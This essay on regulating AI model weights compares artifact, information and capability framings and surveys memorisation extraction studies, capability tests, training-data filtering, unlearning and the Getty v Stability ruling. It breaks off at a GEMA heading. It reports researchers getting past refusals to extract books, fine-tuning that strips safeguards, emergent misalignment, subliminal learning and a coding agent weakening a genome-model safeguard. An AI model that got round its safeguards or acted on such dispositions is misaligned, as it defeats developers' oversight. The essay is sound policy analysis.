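# Should AI model weights be regulated as artifacts, as information or as capabilities?

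## What model weights are and three ways the law can describe them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. The model's architecture is the fixed plan of calculations that uses these numbers, and the two together make up the working model. Someone who has both can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on, instead of being limited to the uses its owner allows. So the weights seem like a natural thing to regulate when governments worry about what an advanced model might let people do.

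The legal category of weights is much less clear. A rule can treat them as an object that someone holds and hands over, as information that someone discloses, or as what gives a system its capabilities. The choice affects who has to obey the rule and how people can evade it. Choosing well is hard without at least a rough idea of where weights come from and what people do with them.

### How training sets the weights

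A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network made of layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are mostly the strengths of those connections. Text enters as numbers, each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives from the previous layer, and the last layer produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An untrained network's predictions are more or less random. Training software feeds the network a passage, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved the prediction. Over trillions of tokens the predictions become good, which turns out to require much that looks like knowledge of grammar, arithmetic, chemistry and programming.

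This first stage, pre-training, is the expensive one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then adjusts the same weights so that the model follows instructions, answers in a useful form and declines some requests.

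Developers choose the data and the architecture, but they don't pick the individual weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) observes in a discussion of copyright that the training process determines the weights, whereas programmers write code by hand. People also can't read weights the way they read code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Rozenshtein set the source code of a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from the weights without running the model or analyzing it with heavy computation. Rozenshtein, a law professor, was arguing one side of a free-speech dispute, but this observation holds whichever side is right.

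### A 140 GB file and what it takes to run it

If a model has 70 billion weights and each is stored in two bytes, the weights take up about 140 GB. One such model is the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, from a group of Swiss public institutions. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens with 4,096 chips. The resulting weights fit on a portable drive, and sending them over a one-gigabit internet connection at full speed would take about 19 minutes.

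In one common format, described in PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a weights file consists of a short header followed by raw numbers, with no executable code. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* prints part of the header of GPT-2, an early and very small language model. One entry names a block of 768 numbers, gives their format, and marks where the block starts and stops in the file. A customs officer who opened the 140 GB file would learn the names and sizes of its blocks but almost nothing about what the model can do.

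To get an answer from the weights, a person also needs code that implements the architecture, a tokenizer (the table and program that turn text into numbers and back), and suitable hardware. For Apertus, the code and tokenizer are free. The code is in a public software library, the tokenizer comes with the weights, and the published instructions are about two dozen lines long. Hardware is more of an obstacle. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) calculates the requirements for another model of the same size. The weights alone exceed the 80 GB of memory on an H100, a widely used data-centre chip, so the user needs two such chips or a compressed version of the model, and each conversation takes up more memory. Most laptops cannot meet these requirements, but a small company can easily afford hardware that does.

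The weights file doesn't contain everything the public calls "the AI". Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds an interface, web access and filters that screen what goes in and comes out. A copy of the weights doesn't include those filters. A model's trained tendency to refuse requests is stored in the weights, but anyone who has them can usually remove it with further training.

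### What people do with weights

Copying model weights produces a second, identical file. The original holder still has the first file and may never notice that it was copied.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually far cheaper than the original training. It produces a file of about the same size with different numbers in it, and it can add a skill, change the model's tone or remove a safeguard. Further training can also be extensive enough to make it unclear whether the result is still the same model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on another two trillion tokens, after which it could handle images and sound as well as text. A rule that named the 2025 model would need to specify whether it also covers the 2026 one.

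Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the 140 GB file shrinks to 35 GB and fits on a single H100. Harvard Edge puts the loss in accuracy at roughly 2 to 5 percent. Companies other than the original developer can also quantise a model. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, for example, is an eight-bit version of a Meta model and is about half the original size.

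Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without transferring any files. Someone puts many questions to a "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains a "student" model on them. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art models. Developers also distil their own models to make them cheaper to run, as the makers of Apertus did for some of the 16 compact models described by CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre.

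An open-weight release puts the weights file where anyone may download it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can then modify, host and redistribute the model where the developer cannot monitor them. A hosting site can take down its own copy, which stops casual users, but nobody can recall the copies others have already downloaded. The term "open-weight" implies less than "open source", since many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. Downloads are not always anonymous. Xu and colleagues publish nearly everything, but their download page records each user's assent to an acceptable-use policy.

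Hosted access keeps the weights on the provider's servers. The user sends a prompt and receives a reply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses that the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. One model can be available both ways. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), people can use the larger Apertus 1.5 in an online chat or download the same weights from a public site. The line between holding and using weights is not perfectly sharp, because some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites researchers who used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from the downloadable Llama-2 and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model whose file they never possessed.

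### The artifact, information and capability framings

Under the artifact framing, the law regulates who has the file, much as it regulates who has a precision lathe that needs an export licence. Officials want to know where the lathe is, who owns it and who is about to receive it, and the law already has rules for possessing, transferring, seizing and destroying such objects. Unlike an exporter who ships a lathe, however, someone who sends a weights file can keep a copy.

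Under the information framing, the law looks at what someone has disclosed and to whom, as it does with a classified document. The harm comes when an unauthorised person reads the document, and taking it back does not make them forget what it said. This framing has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the first, the weights themselves are the information, so publishing them is the disclosure. In the second, the information is the text the model holds or produces, which can be disclosed without the weights being transferred. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, carried an argument of the second kind, that a user abroad might coax schematics for an advanced radar component out of a hosted model without access to its weights.

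Under the capability framing, regulation depends on what a model can do, or what a person can do with its help. The closest parallel is a licensed activity such as flying an airliner, where a pilot's licence depends on tested skill, not on which manuals the pilot owns. The 2023 US executive order on AI took this approach when it defined a class of models partly by high performance at dangerous tasks, including models that could easily be modified to reach that performance. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls this a definition by capability.

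Lawyers already sort real cases along similar lines. In June 2026, an order made the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) discusses that order and distinguishes control over the weights, over dangerous content the model might produce, and over any access to the running model. Control over access is close to the capability framing but not identical, because access is only the means by which users reach the model's abilities.

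Three cases show how the framings differ. If an employee copies the 140 GB file onto a drive, takes it home and leaves it in a drawer, that is a complete violation under the artifact framing, even though nobody has read anything or done anything new. If a customer of the hosted version extracts the radar schematic, the file stays where it was, and the information framing is the one that covers the loss. If a rival company distils the model, it has no copy of the file and perhaps no secret text, but its own model can now do much of what the original could. Only the capability framing describes that directly.

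### Text, abilities and dispositions

"Dangerous weights" can mean at least three things, and the same 140 GB may contain all of them.

A model may hold passages of its training material that a user can retrieve nearly word for word, whether from a novel, a patient's file or a weapons manual. The hazard existed before the model did, and someone who has the original can compare it with the model's output. Copyright lawyers are particularly interested in such passages. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) examines whether a work is "fixed" in weights, in the statutory sense, when people can reliably reproduce it from them.

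An ability is different, because no passage in the training material matches it. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless illustration: a model that has seen enough English Romantic poetry can write new verse in that style. Put software flaws in place of poems and the result may be a model that finds flaws nobody has written about. There is no document to point to, and deleting any single source from the training data might make no difference. (Deciding whether a given answer is recall or ability takes tests of its own.)

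The third hazard is a disposition to behave badly, as distinct from the ability to do so. A model may be able to deceive when a user asks for a deceptive character in a story, without being disposed to deceive its users unasked. The 2023 order blurred this distinction somewhat by listing evasion of human control among tasks at which a model might perform well. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, do name a propensity to deceive users and developers as a risk in its own right, but grant that experts dispute how well laboratory evidence of it predicts behaviour in real use.

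Dispositions can also be hard to spot in training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts experiments in which researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes showed a fondness for cats. It is unclear how general the effect is, since the paper's title ties it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights. But the experiments show that a search for objectionable text can find nothing in data that still transmits a trait.

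### The order of a drafter's choices

Someone drafting a rule on weights should start with the hazard, because each existing legal form (a control list, a secrecy rule, a licence) suits some hazards better than others. If the worry about the 70-billion-parameter model is that it helps novices break into computer networks, the hazard is a capability, and the drafter should describe it as one before consulting any statute.

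The drafter must next choose the legal object, the thing the rule regulates, which could be the file, the outputs, the running service or the company. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends limiting "model" to the trained parameters and their architecture, and coining a new term rather than broadening that one. A narrow definition has clear boundaries, but the drafter must still say expressly whether the rule covers the 35 GB quantised version, fine-tuned versions and models distilled from the original.

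The trigger, the fact that brings a rule into play, is a separate choice from the duties the rule imposes, a distinction Ball and Ramakrishnan usefully draw. A statute could apply to a company because of what it spends on research each year and then require it to test its models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sorts possible thresholds by whether they are based on the developer, the cost, the model or its uses, and advises starting from the purpose of the rule. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to measure, but LawAI warns that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

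The drafter then has to name the regulated act: training, possessing, copying, transferring, publishing, giving access, fine-tuning or using. The trigger and the act can come from different framings. For example, the rule "No one may publish the weights of a model that passes this hacking test" has a capability trigger, but the act it regulates belongs to the artifact framing, or to the information framing if the drafter thinks of publication as disclosure. Much confusion in debates about weights seems to come from treating such a rule as if it belonged to only one framing.

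The drafter considers enforcement last, but problems with it can mean starting again. Someone has to be able to detect a violation and do something useful about it. The provider of a hosted model can close a user's account the same day. If the violation is sending 140 GB of weights to a friend, the authorities may never learn of it, and if they do, someone may already have made another copy.

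## Finding out whether a hazard is stored text or learned ability

When a tester asks the 70-billion-parameter model a dangerous question and gets a correct answer, the model may have recited part of a manual that was in its training data, or it may have worked the answer out from a broad knowledge of the field. The tester can't tell which from the answer. The developer could have left a manual out of the training data, but a rule that makes developers delete dangerous documents won't help much if the model worked the answer out.

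Researchers have several tests that can help distinguish stored text from learned ability. Most of these tests can show that a text or an ability is present, but they rarely show that it is absent. A drafter who wants to write one of them into a rule should know about this limit.

### Extraction tests for stored content

An extraction test tries to make a model output a known piece of its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) distinguish extraction from memorisation in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They count a text as memorised if the weights encode it in some way, even if nobody has extracted it. A successful extraction is therefore good evidence of memorisation, but a failed one may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt.

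The usual test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Cooper and colleagues refined this by calculating the probability of the exact continuation, multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. If the model gives every correct token a 90 percent chance, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, or one success in a thousand tries. Even this threshold requires an average of about 87 percent per token, and ordinary prose is hardly ever that predictable to a model that hasn't memorised it.

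The researchers ran the test on 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000, moving through each book about ten characters at a time. They picked half the books at random and deliberately chose the rest, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They also ran the test on cases where it should find no memorized books. Books published in 2025, after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models, yielded only copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, yielded only passages quoted widely online, such as verses from the King James Bible.

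The results were very uneven. Llama 3.1 70B, the same size as the model in this section's opening example, had memorised only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen Books3 passages. But passages with at least a 1 percent chance of extraction covered 91 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with at least a 50 percent chance covered 43 percent. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, the figure at the 1 percent threshold was 0.4 percent. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", added the chapter headings as it generated the text, and got back a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book. Anyone worried about a particular document therefore needs a test for that document, because an average extraction rate is close to useless for this purpose.

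A test that finds no stored text deserves much less trust than one that does. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. Tests that require exact matches also miss a good deal of stored text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from the model OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42 to 2.57 percent when the test allowed small differences. Some passages went from no measurable risk of extraction to a probability above 85 percent.

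Hosted models are harder to test because the tester can't see the probabilities and the provider has added refusals and filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) tested four commercial models on 13 books in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked for a verbatim continuation and, if the reply was close enough, kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had tried many scrambled versions of the request. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, the researchers recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude, 76.8 percent from Gemini, 70.3 percent from Grok and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.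 Most of the experiments with copyrighted books yielded 10 percent or less.

GPT-4.1 refused to go on after the first chapter, so its 4 percent measures how well the refusals worked, and the weights may hold far more. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give good reason to suspect that hosted models in general hold more text than they normally reproduce. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7 percent of a test book on average, in runs of at most 26 words. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, with single verbatim runs of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Virginia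 Woolf's novels worked about as well, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories, which had presumably not been in the original training data, led the models to reproduce very little. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning restored access to text the weights already held.

The headline figure needs some discounting. Liu and colleagues counted a word as reproduced if it fell in a matching run of five or more words in any of 100 attempts. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, about three-quarters of the counted words were in runs of only five to nine. The long runs are stronger evidence of stored text. Runs of more than 50 words covered 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output. Liu and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B. Text was easy to extract from the version without instruction training, the instruction-trained version gave almost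 none, and fine-tuning recovered most of what had seemed to be missing. So when a developer reports that a model won't recite a text, the text may still be stored in the weights. This matters most for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can do the fine-tuning.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can output a text without having stored it. Their example is 2 to the power of 100, a 31-digit number that a model might have seen in training or might calculate. This is a fair objection to extraction tests on arithmetic, stock phrases and routine code, but it has little force when a model reproduces 300 pages of a novel. Technical instructions probably fall in between, since a standard procedure may have only a few sensible wordings.

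These studies looked at books because copyright suits had created interest in the question. (The German *GEMA* and English *Getty* judgments both considered whether stored text makes the weights themselves a copy.) None of the studies looked for hazardous documents. Popular novels are an easy case because many copies and excerpts are online, and repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely. An obscure technical report would probably be harder to extract, but that needs to be tested.

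### How much text can the weights hold?

A rough calculation gives the maximum amount of data a model can store. Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could predict them only by storing them. As the dataset grew, the amount stored levelled off at between 3.5 and 4 bits per parameter. The paper's headline figure is 3.6.

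At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can store 252 billion bits, or 31.5 GB, less than a quarter of its 140 GB file. The rest of the file is not spare room for more text. When Morris and colleagues doubled the bits used for each parameter from 16 to 32, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The training data contained 15 trillion tokens. Ahmed and colleagues equate 50 tokens with about 38 words, or between four and five characters a token. At four characters a token and one byte a character, the training text comes to 60 TB, and the weights could hold about one part in 1,900 of it, or 0.05 percent. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at around 7 TB, but that would be half a byte per token, which looks too low for uncompressed text. Compression matters because a model needn't store text letter by letter. But even if the 60 TB could shrink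 to 7 TB, the weights would have room for less than half of 1 percent of it.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is uncertain for a model with 70 billion parameters, because the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had only 1.5 billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from tests using made-up facts, which would give 17.5 GB for a model that size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels and arrives at about 0.8 bits, or 7 GB. The estimate evidently depends on the experimental set-up. All of these figures are far smaller than the training data, however, so it is safe to say that the weights are not a compressed archive of everything the model has read.

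The weights may still contain a given document. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so 32 GB could hold more than 110,000 texts of that length uncompressed, and a short weapons manual would take up almost none of that space. Training also divides the space unevenly among texts, as the contrast between Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim* shows. The calculation does suggest that a model keeps little of most documents. Morris and colleagues found that once a dataset of real text outgrew a model's capacity, the model kept less about individual samples and began to learn general, reusable patterns. Much of what a large model can do presumably comes from those patterns, which an extraction test can't find.

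### Testing for learned ability

A capability evaluation sets a model tasks and scores the results. To separate ability from recall, testers need tasks whose answers can't have been in the training data. For the hacking example, they could plant a new flaw in a program written last week and ask the model to find it. If the model succeeds, it has not recalled the answer from its training data. Testers can also change details of a familiar problem, such as names and numbers. If the score drops sharply, that suggests the model was reciting the original solution.

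Many evaluations are less informative. One common test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. They discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately so that a model couldn't compare it with the others. This made the test harder to game, but it still measured factual knowledge, and a model can know facts about pathogens without being able to use them.

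Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model may lack the ability, refuse to use it, or need a better prompt. So testers put worked examples in the prompt, try to get round refusals, and fine-tune the model to see how much additional training it takes for the ability to appear. If a little fine-tuning on unrelated text brings an ability back, the ability was already in the weights and a later safeguard was masking it. If even long training on relevant material has little effect, the model probably never had the ability. Testers can also train a probe, a simple predictor that takes the numbers passing between the model's layers as input, to check whether those numbers carry knowledge that doesn't show in the output. Fine-tuning and probing both need more access than an ordinary user has, so a rule that calls for them has to require the developer to give testers the weights, or at least a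 way to fine-tune the model.

Scores and probes don't measure how much a model helps a person, so researchers use uplift trials. They randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task. One group may use the model, books and the internet, while the other may use only books and the internet. The difference in their results is the uplift. Of all these tests, an uplift trial comes closest to measuring the harm that a capability rule is about, but it is slow and expensive, and researchers have to substitute a harmless task when the real one is dangerous. It also can't distinguish stored text from learned ability, because the uplift would be the same whether the model helped people by reciting a manual or by reasoning. A drafter who only wants to limit what users can achieve doesn't need that distinction, but it matters for a rule that orders the removal of content.

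Without a comparison group, such results are hard to interpret. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to weaken a safeguard in a genome model. It took one weekend and about $760. Black, an expert, had needed several weeks for the original version of the experiment. The agent may not account for the whole difference, because Lukosiute had training code that nobody had published when Black did his work. The three authors believe the agent made the job meaningfully easier, but say a precise estimate would require a study with treatment and control groups.

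### Facts and dispositions that no document states

Even someone who knew everything in a model's training data could not be sure what the model had learned from it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact that a censor had removed. They referred to Paris as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from known cities, all at least 2,000 km away. The statements did not name Paris or give any other information about it. When asked which country City 50337 was in, or what people there ate, the model answered correctly far more often than the baseline. Other models in the study learned the bias of a coin from individual flips, or described a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs.

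Similarly, a developer might delete every sentence that states a dangerous fact but leave hundreds that imply it. The experiment's conditions were favourable, however. The models saw thousands of examples bearing on a handful of simple unknowns, and the researchers still called the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models. They left open whether it extends to anything complicated. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that newer models would do better still. Later work has found a wider range of such inferences. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines how models use facts from earlier training to interpret examples of behaviour they see later. It also cites evidence that models can describe the behaviour they are being trained to display, although the training examples never describe it.

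Dispositions are even harder to trace to text that a censor could find. Liu and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one narrow task, writing insecure code. The model then misbehaved across unrelated domains, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Someone who inspected the fine-tuning data for dangerous opinions would have found programs with security holes, which are concerning but would hardly lead anyone to predict bad behaviour in conversations unrelated to programming.

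Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher through number sequences, is a purer case. Inspecting the data doesn't reveal the trait, so testers have to compare the model's behavior before and after training. The tests already described don't do this. An extraction test would recover harmless numbers or flawed programs, and a capability evaluation would measure whether the model can deceive, not whether it tends to.

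### Filtering hazardous material out before training

The most direct test of what deleting content achieves is to train the same model with and without it. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology, which removed about 8 percent of the main training documents. In a gentler version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those that looked harmless. Such filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

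When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered ones scored no better than chance on the biology questions. They did as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the filtered models still resisted. Safeguards that developers add after training had failed more than ten times sooner. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much for a determined attacker. They think good data would be the larger obstacle, since the harmless dataset they used, along with its test questions, had cost its makers over $200,000.

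Filtering did not stop the models from using information they were given. Filtered models answered well when the question came with the abstract of a relevant paper. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the abstract can also read it, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single abstract, but it is less reassuring for an AI agent that can search thousands of papers and combine them.

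Their models were small and not very capable, so it is unclear whether the result holds for larger ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism. It describes a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and the method became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models also responded better to refusal training than unfiltered ones, which answers the worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know.

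Removing knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning, has a much poorer record. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported that a few steps of fine-tuning could undo existing refusal and unlearning safeguards, and offered a method that survived hundreds of steps. O'Brien and colleagues left that method out of their comparison because later tests had found that it held up poorly under fine-tuning and damaged the model's other abilities. They did test circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its processing of harmful material. It worked well at first, but the biology knowledge soon returned when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no such effect on the filtered models. By the relearning test, circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, while filtering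 had kept most of it from forming. It may be that nobody yet knows how to carry out an order to "delete" dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

Evidence from genome models, which learn from DNA sequences as language models learn from text, makes filtering training data look less effective. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. The developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms, so that releasing the weights would not spread the ability to design human pathogens. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the omission did weaken the model's performance on human viruses.

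Later training can restore some of that performance, though the recovery in one test was modest. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses of the excluded kind and then tested its predictions about a virus it had not been trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the original model did no better than guessing, the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning quickly restored Evo 2's performance on species closely related to those in the new data but helped much less with more distant groups. They also found that the original model's internal representations already predicted the properties of human viruses about as well as a model trained without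 any filter, so in that respect the filter had not removed the ability it targeted.

Righetti and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the coding agent's help and saw an improvement on unseen viruses that was not statistically significant. They rate the present risk from an altered Evo 2 as low, mainly because other public models already do better. They worry that later, more capable models may depend on the same kind of safeguard, which no longer takes an expert to remove.

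One plausible reason filtering held up better in the language models is that the biology questions tested particular facts, which a model can't easily infer from the rest of its training data. Viruses, by contrast, share much of their structure with their relatives, and perhaps some with the organisms that stayed in the data, so much of what the developers removed was still there in another form. The comparison is loose, because the experiments measured different things.

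### What deletion achieves, and where the line blurs

Deleting text from the data before training works best on stored content, because a model can't recite a passage it wasn't trained on. Finding every copy is difficult, since quotations and near-duplicates remain after the original is removed, as the famous passages in Phi 4 show. After training, the usual safeguards only make the passage harder to extract, and someone with the weights can often undo them.

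How well filtering training data works against a learned ability depends on how much of the data contributes to it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise scientific or technical knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. Removing those documents can make the knowledge slow and expensive to restore, though not impossible. But a model presumably learns to find software flaws from the same code and discussion that teach it to program, so a developer who removed all of that material would also lose the model's most valuable skill. The filtering experiments of O'Brien and colleagues and the work on Evo 2 concerned biology, so they offer little support for a rule that tries to prevent hacking by restricting training data, even if the law would permit one.

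Deletion may even backfire when the hazard is a bad disposition. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two groups of researchers who filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data and then gave the models safety training. The filtered models resisted some attacks less well than unfiltered ones. One explanation is that a model has to know what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this holds for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no exact knowledge, but not for scientific facts. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain both sets of results.

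Factual knowledge is also where the distinction between stored text and learned ability is least clear. If a model can explain a laboratory technique in its own words, there may be no passage to extract, so by the definitions used here it has a learned capability. Yet the knowledge may come from a dozen papers, and removing those papers from the training data might remove it, just as it would remove a stored text. A drafter often needs to know whether the hazard depends on a small set of documents that someone could identify. Word-for-word recall is the clearest sign that it does, but not the only one.

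Stored text and learned ability are also hard to tell apart in models trained on DNA. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) applies extraction tests to Evo 2 in 304 runs, giving it short stretches of sequence and comparing its continuations with the genomes of bacterial viruses and plasmids (small rings of DNA found mostly in bacteria) in its training data. A long match with a novel all but proves that the model stored the text, but a match with a genome is harder to interpret because related organisms share long stretches of sequence and the model may have learned the regularities behind them. Unlike a chapter of Harry Potter, the genome of a dangerous virus is also a set of instructions for making one, so a model that outputs it discloses a text and exercises a capability at the same time. A rule aimed at that hazard should not depend on whether the model memorized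 the sequence or generated it from learned patterns.

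## How courts and regulators have ruled on what weights contain

The rulings on what weights contain come from disputes about photographs, songs and personal data, rather than weapons manuals or hacking. They still matter to someone drafting a rule on dangerous models, because a court applying a ban on weights that "contain" something hazardous would probably look to them. The two best-known rulings seem to contradict each other. On 4 November 2025 an English judge held that the weights of an image generator were not a copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later a Munich court held that the weights behind ChatGPT did contain song lyrics.

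### Getty Images v Stability AI

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in January 2023. Its main claims were that Stability had copied millions of Getty's photographs for training and that some of the model's pictures infringed Getty's copyright. Getty dropped both claims shortly before closing arguments because, according to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures. The remaining claims concerned trade marks and the weights file itself.

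UK copyright law forbids commercial importers and distributors to deal in an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy" of a work. For an article made abroad, the test is whether making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this test because making them had required copying its photographs. It did not argue that the weights were a copy of any photograph or stored one, and on its reading of the statute an infringing process was enough.

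Stability replied that an article must be a physical object and that weights are intangible information. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. The statute defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and she thought this covered methods that did not exist in 1988, such as cloud storage. Otherwise authors would lose protection whenever people passed on electronic copies without a disk. Stability also cited cases in which judges had said that nobody can possess information. She answered that those cases concerned other areas of law and did not settle what "possess" means in a copyright statute. A drafter who wants to ban possession of weights should probably define the word, because another judge might read it more narrowly.

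The judge accepted Getty's argument about articles but rejected its claim, because she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, if only briefly. She relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held Sony's data for a fraction of a second. The chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a photograph. The photographs were in cloud storage and passed through the memory of the training chips, and the weights changed in response. She called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Getty warned that companies could evade UK copyright by training abroad and importing the result, but she didn't think Parliament had meant to cover a model that isn't a copy.

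Much of the ruling depends on what Getty chose not to argue. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data. According to a technical summary agreed for the trial, a network may also use some weights to memorise individual images. But there was no evidence that any of Getty's photographs had been memorised, so the judge didn't have to decide whether a memorised photograph would be a copy.

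She also accepted an expert's calculation that the weights, at 3.44 GB, were far too small to hold all the training images, which took up 220 TB in one of the datasets. The calculation is correct, but like the capacity estimates for language models, it doesn't show that the weights hold none of the images.

According to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, but only on this claim about the weights. Another firm, CMS, reports that an order sealed in January 2026 dismissed the claims Getty had abandoned. Getty was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons discusses the appeal's limits in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal can settle whether an infringing process makes the resulting weights an infringing copy, but it is unlikely to settle how English law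 treats a picture that a model has memorised.

### GEMA v OpenAI and GEMA v Suno

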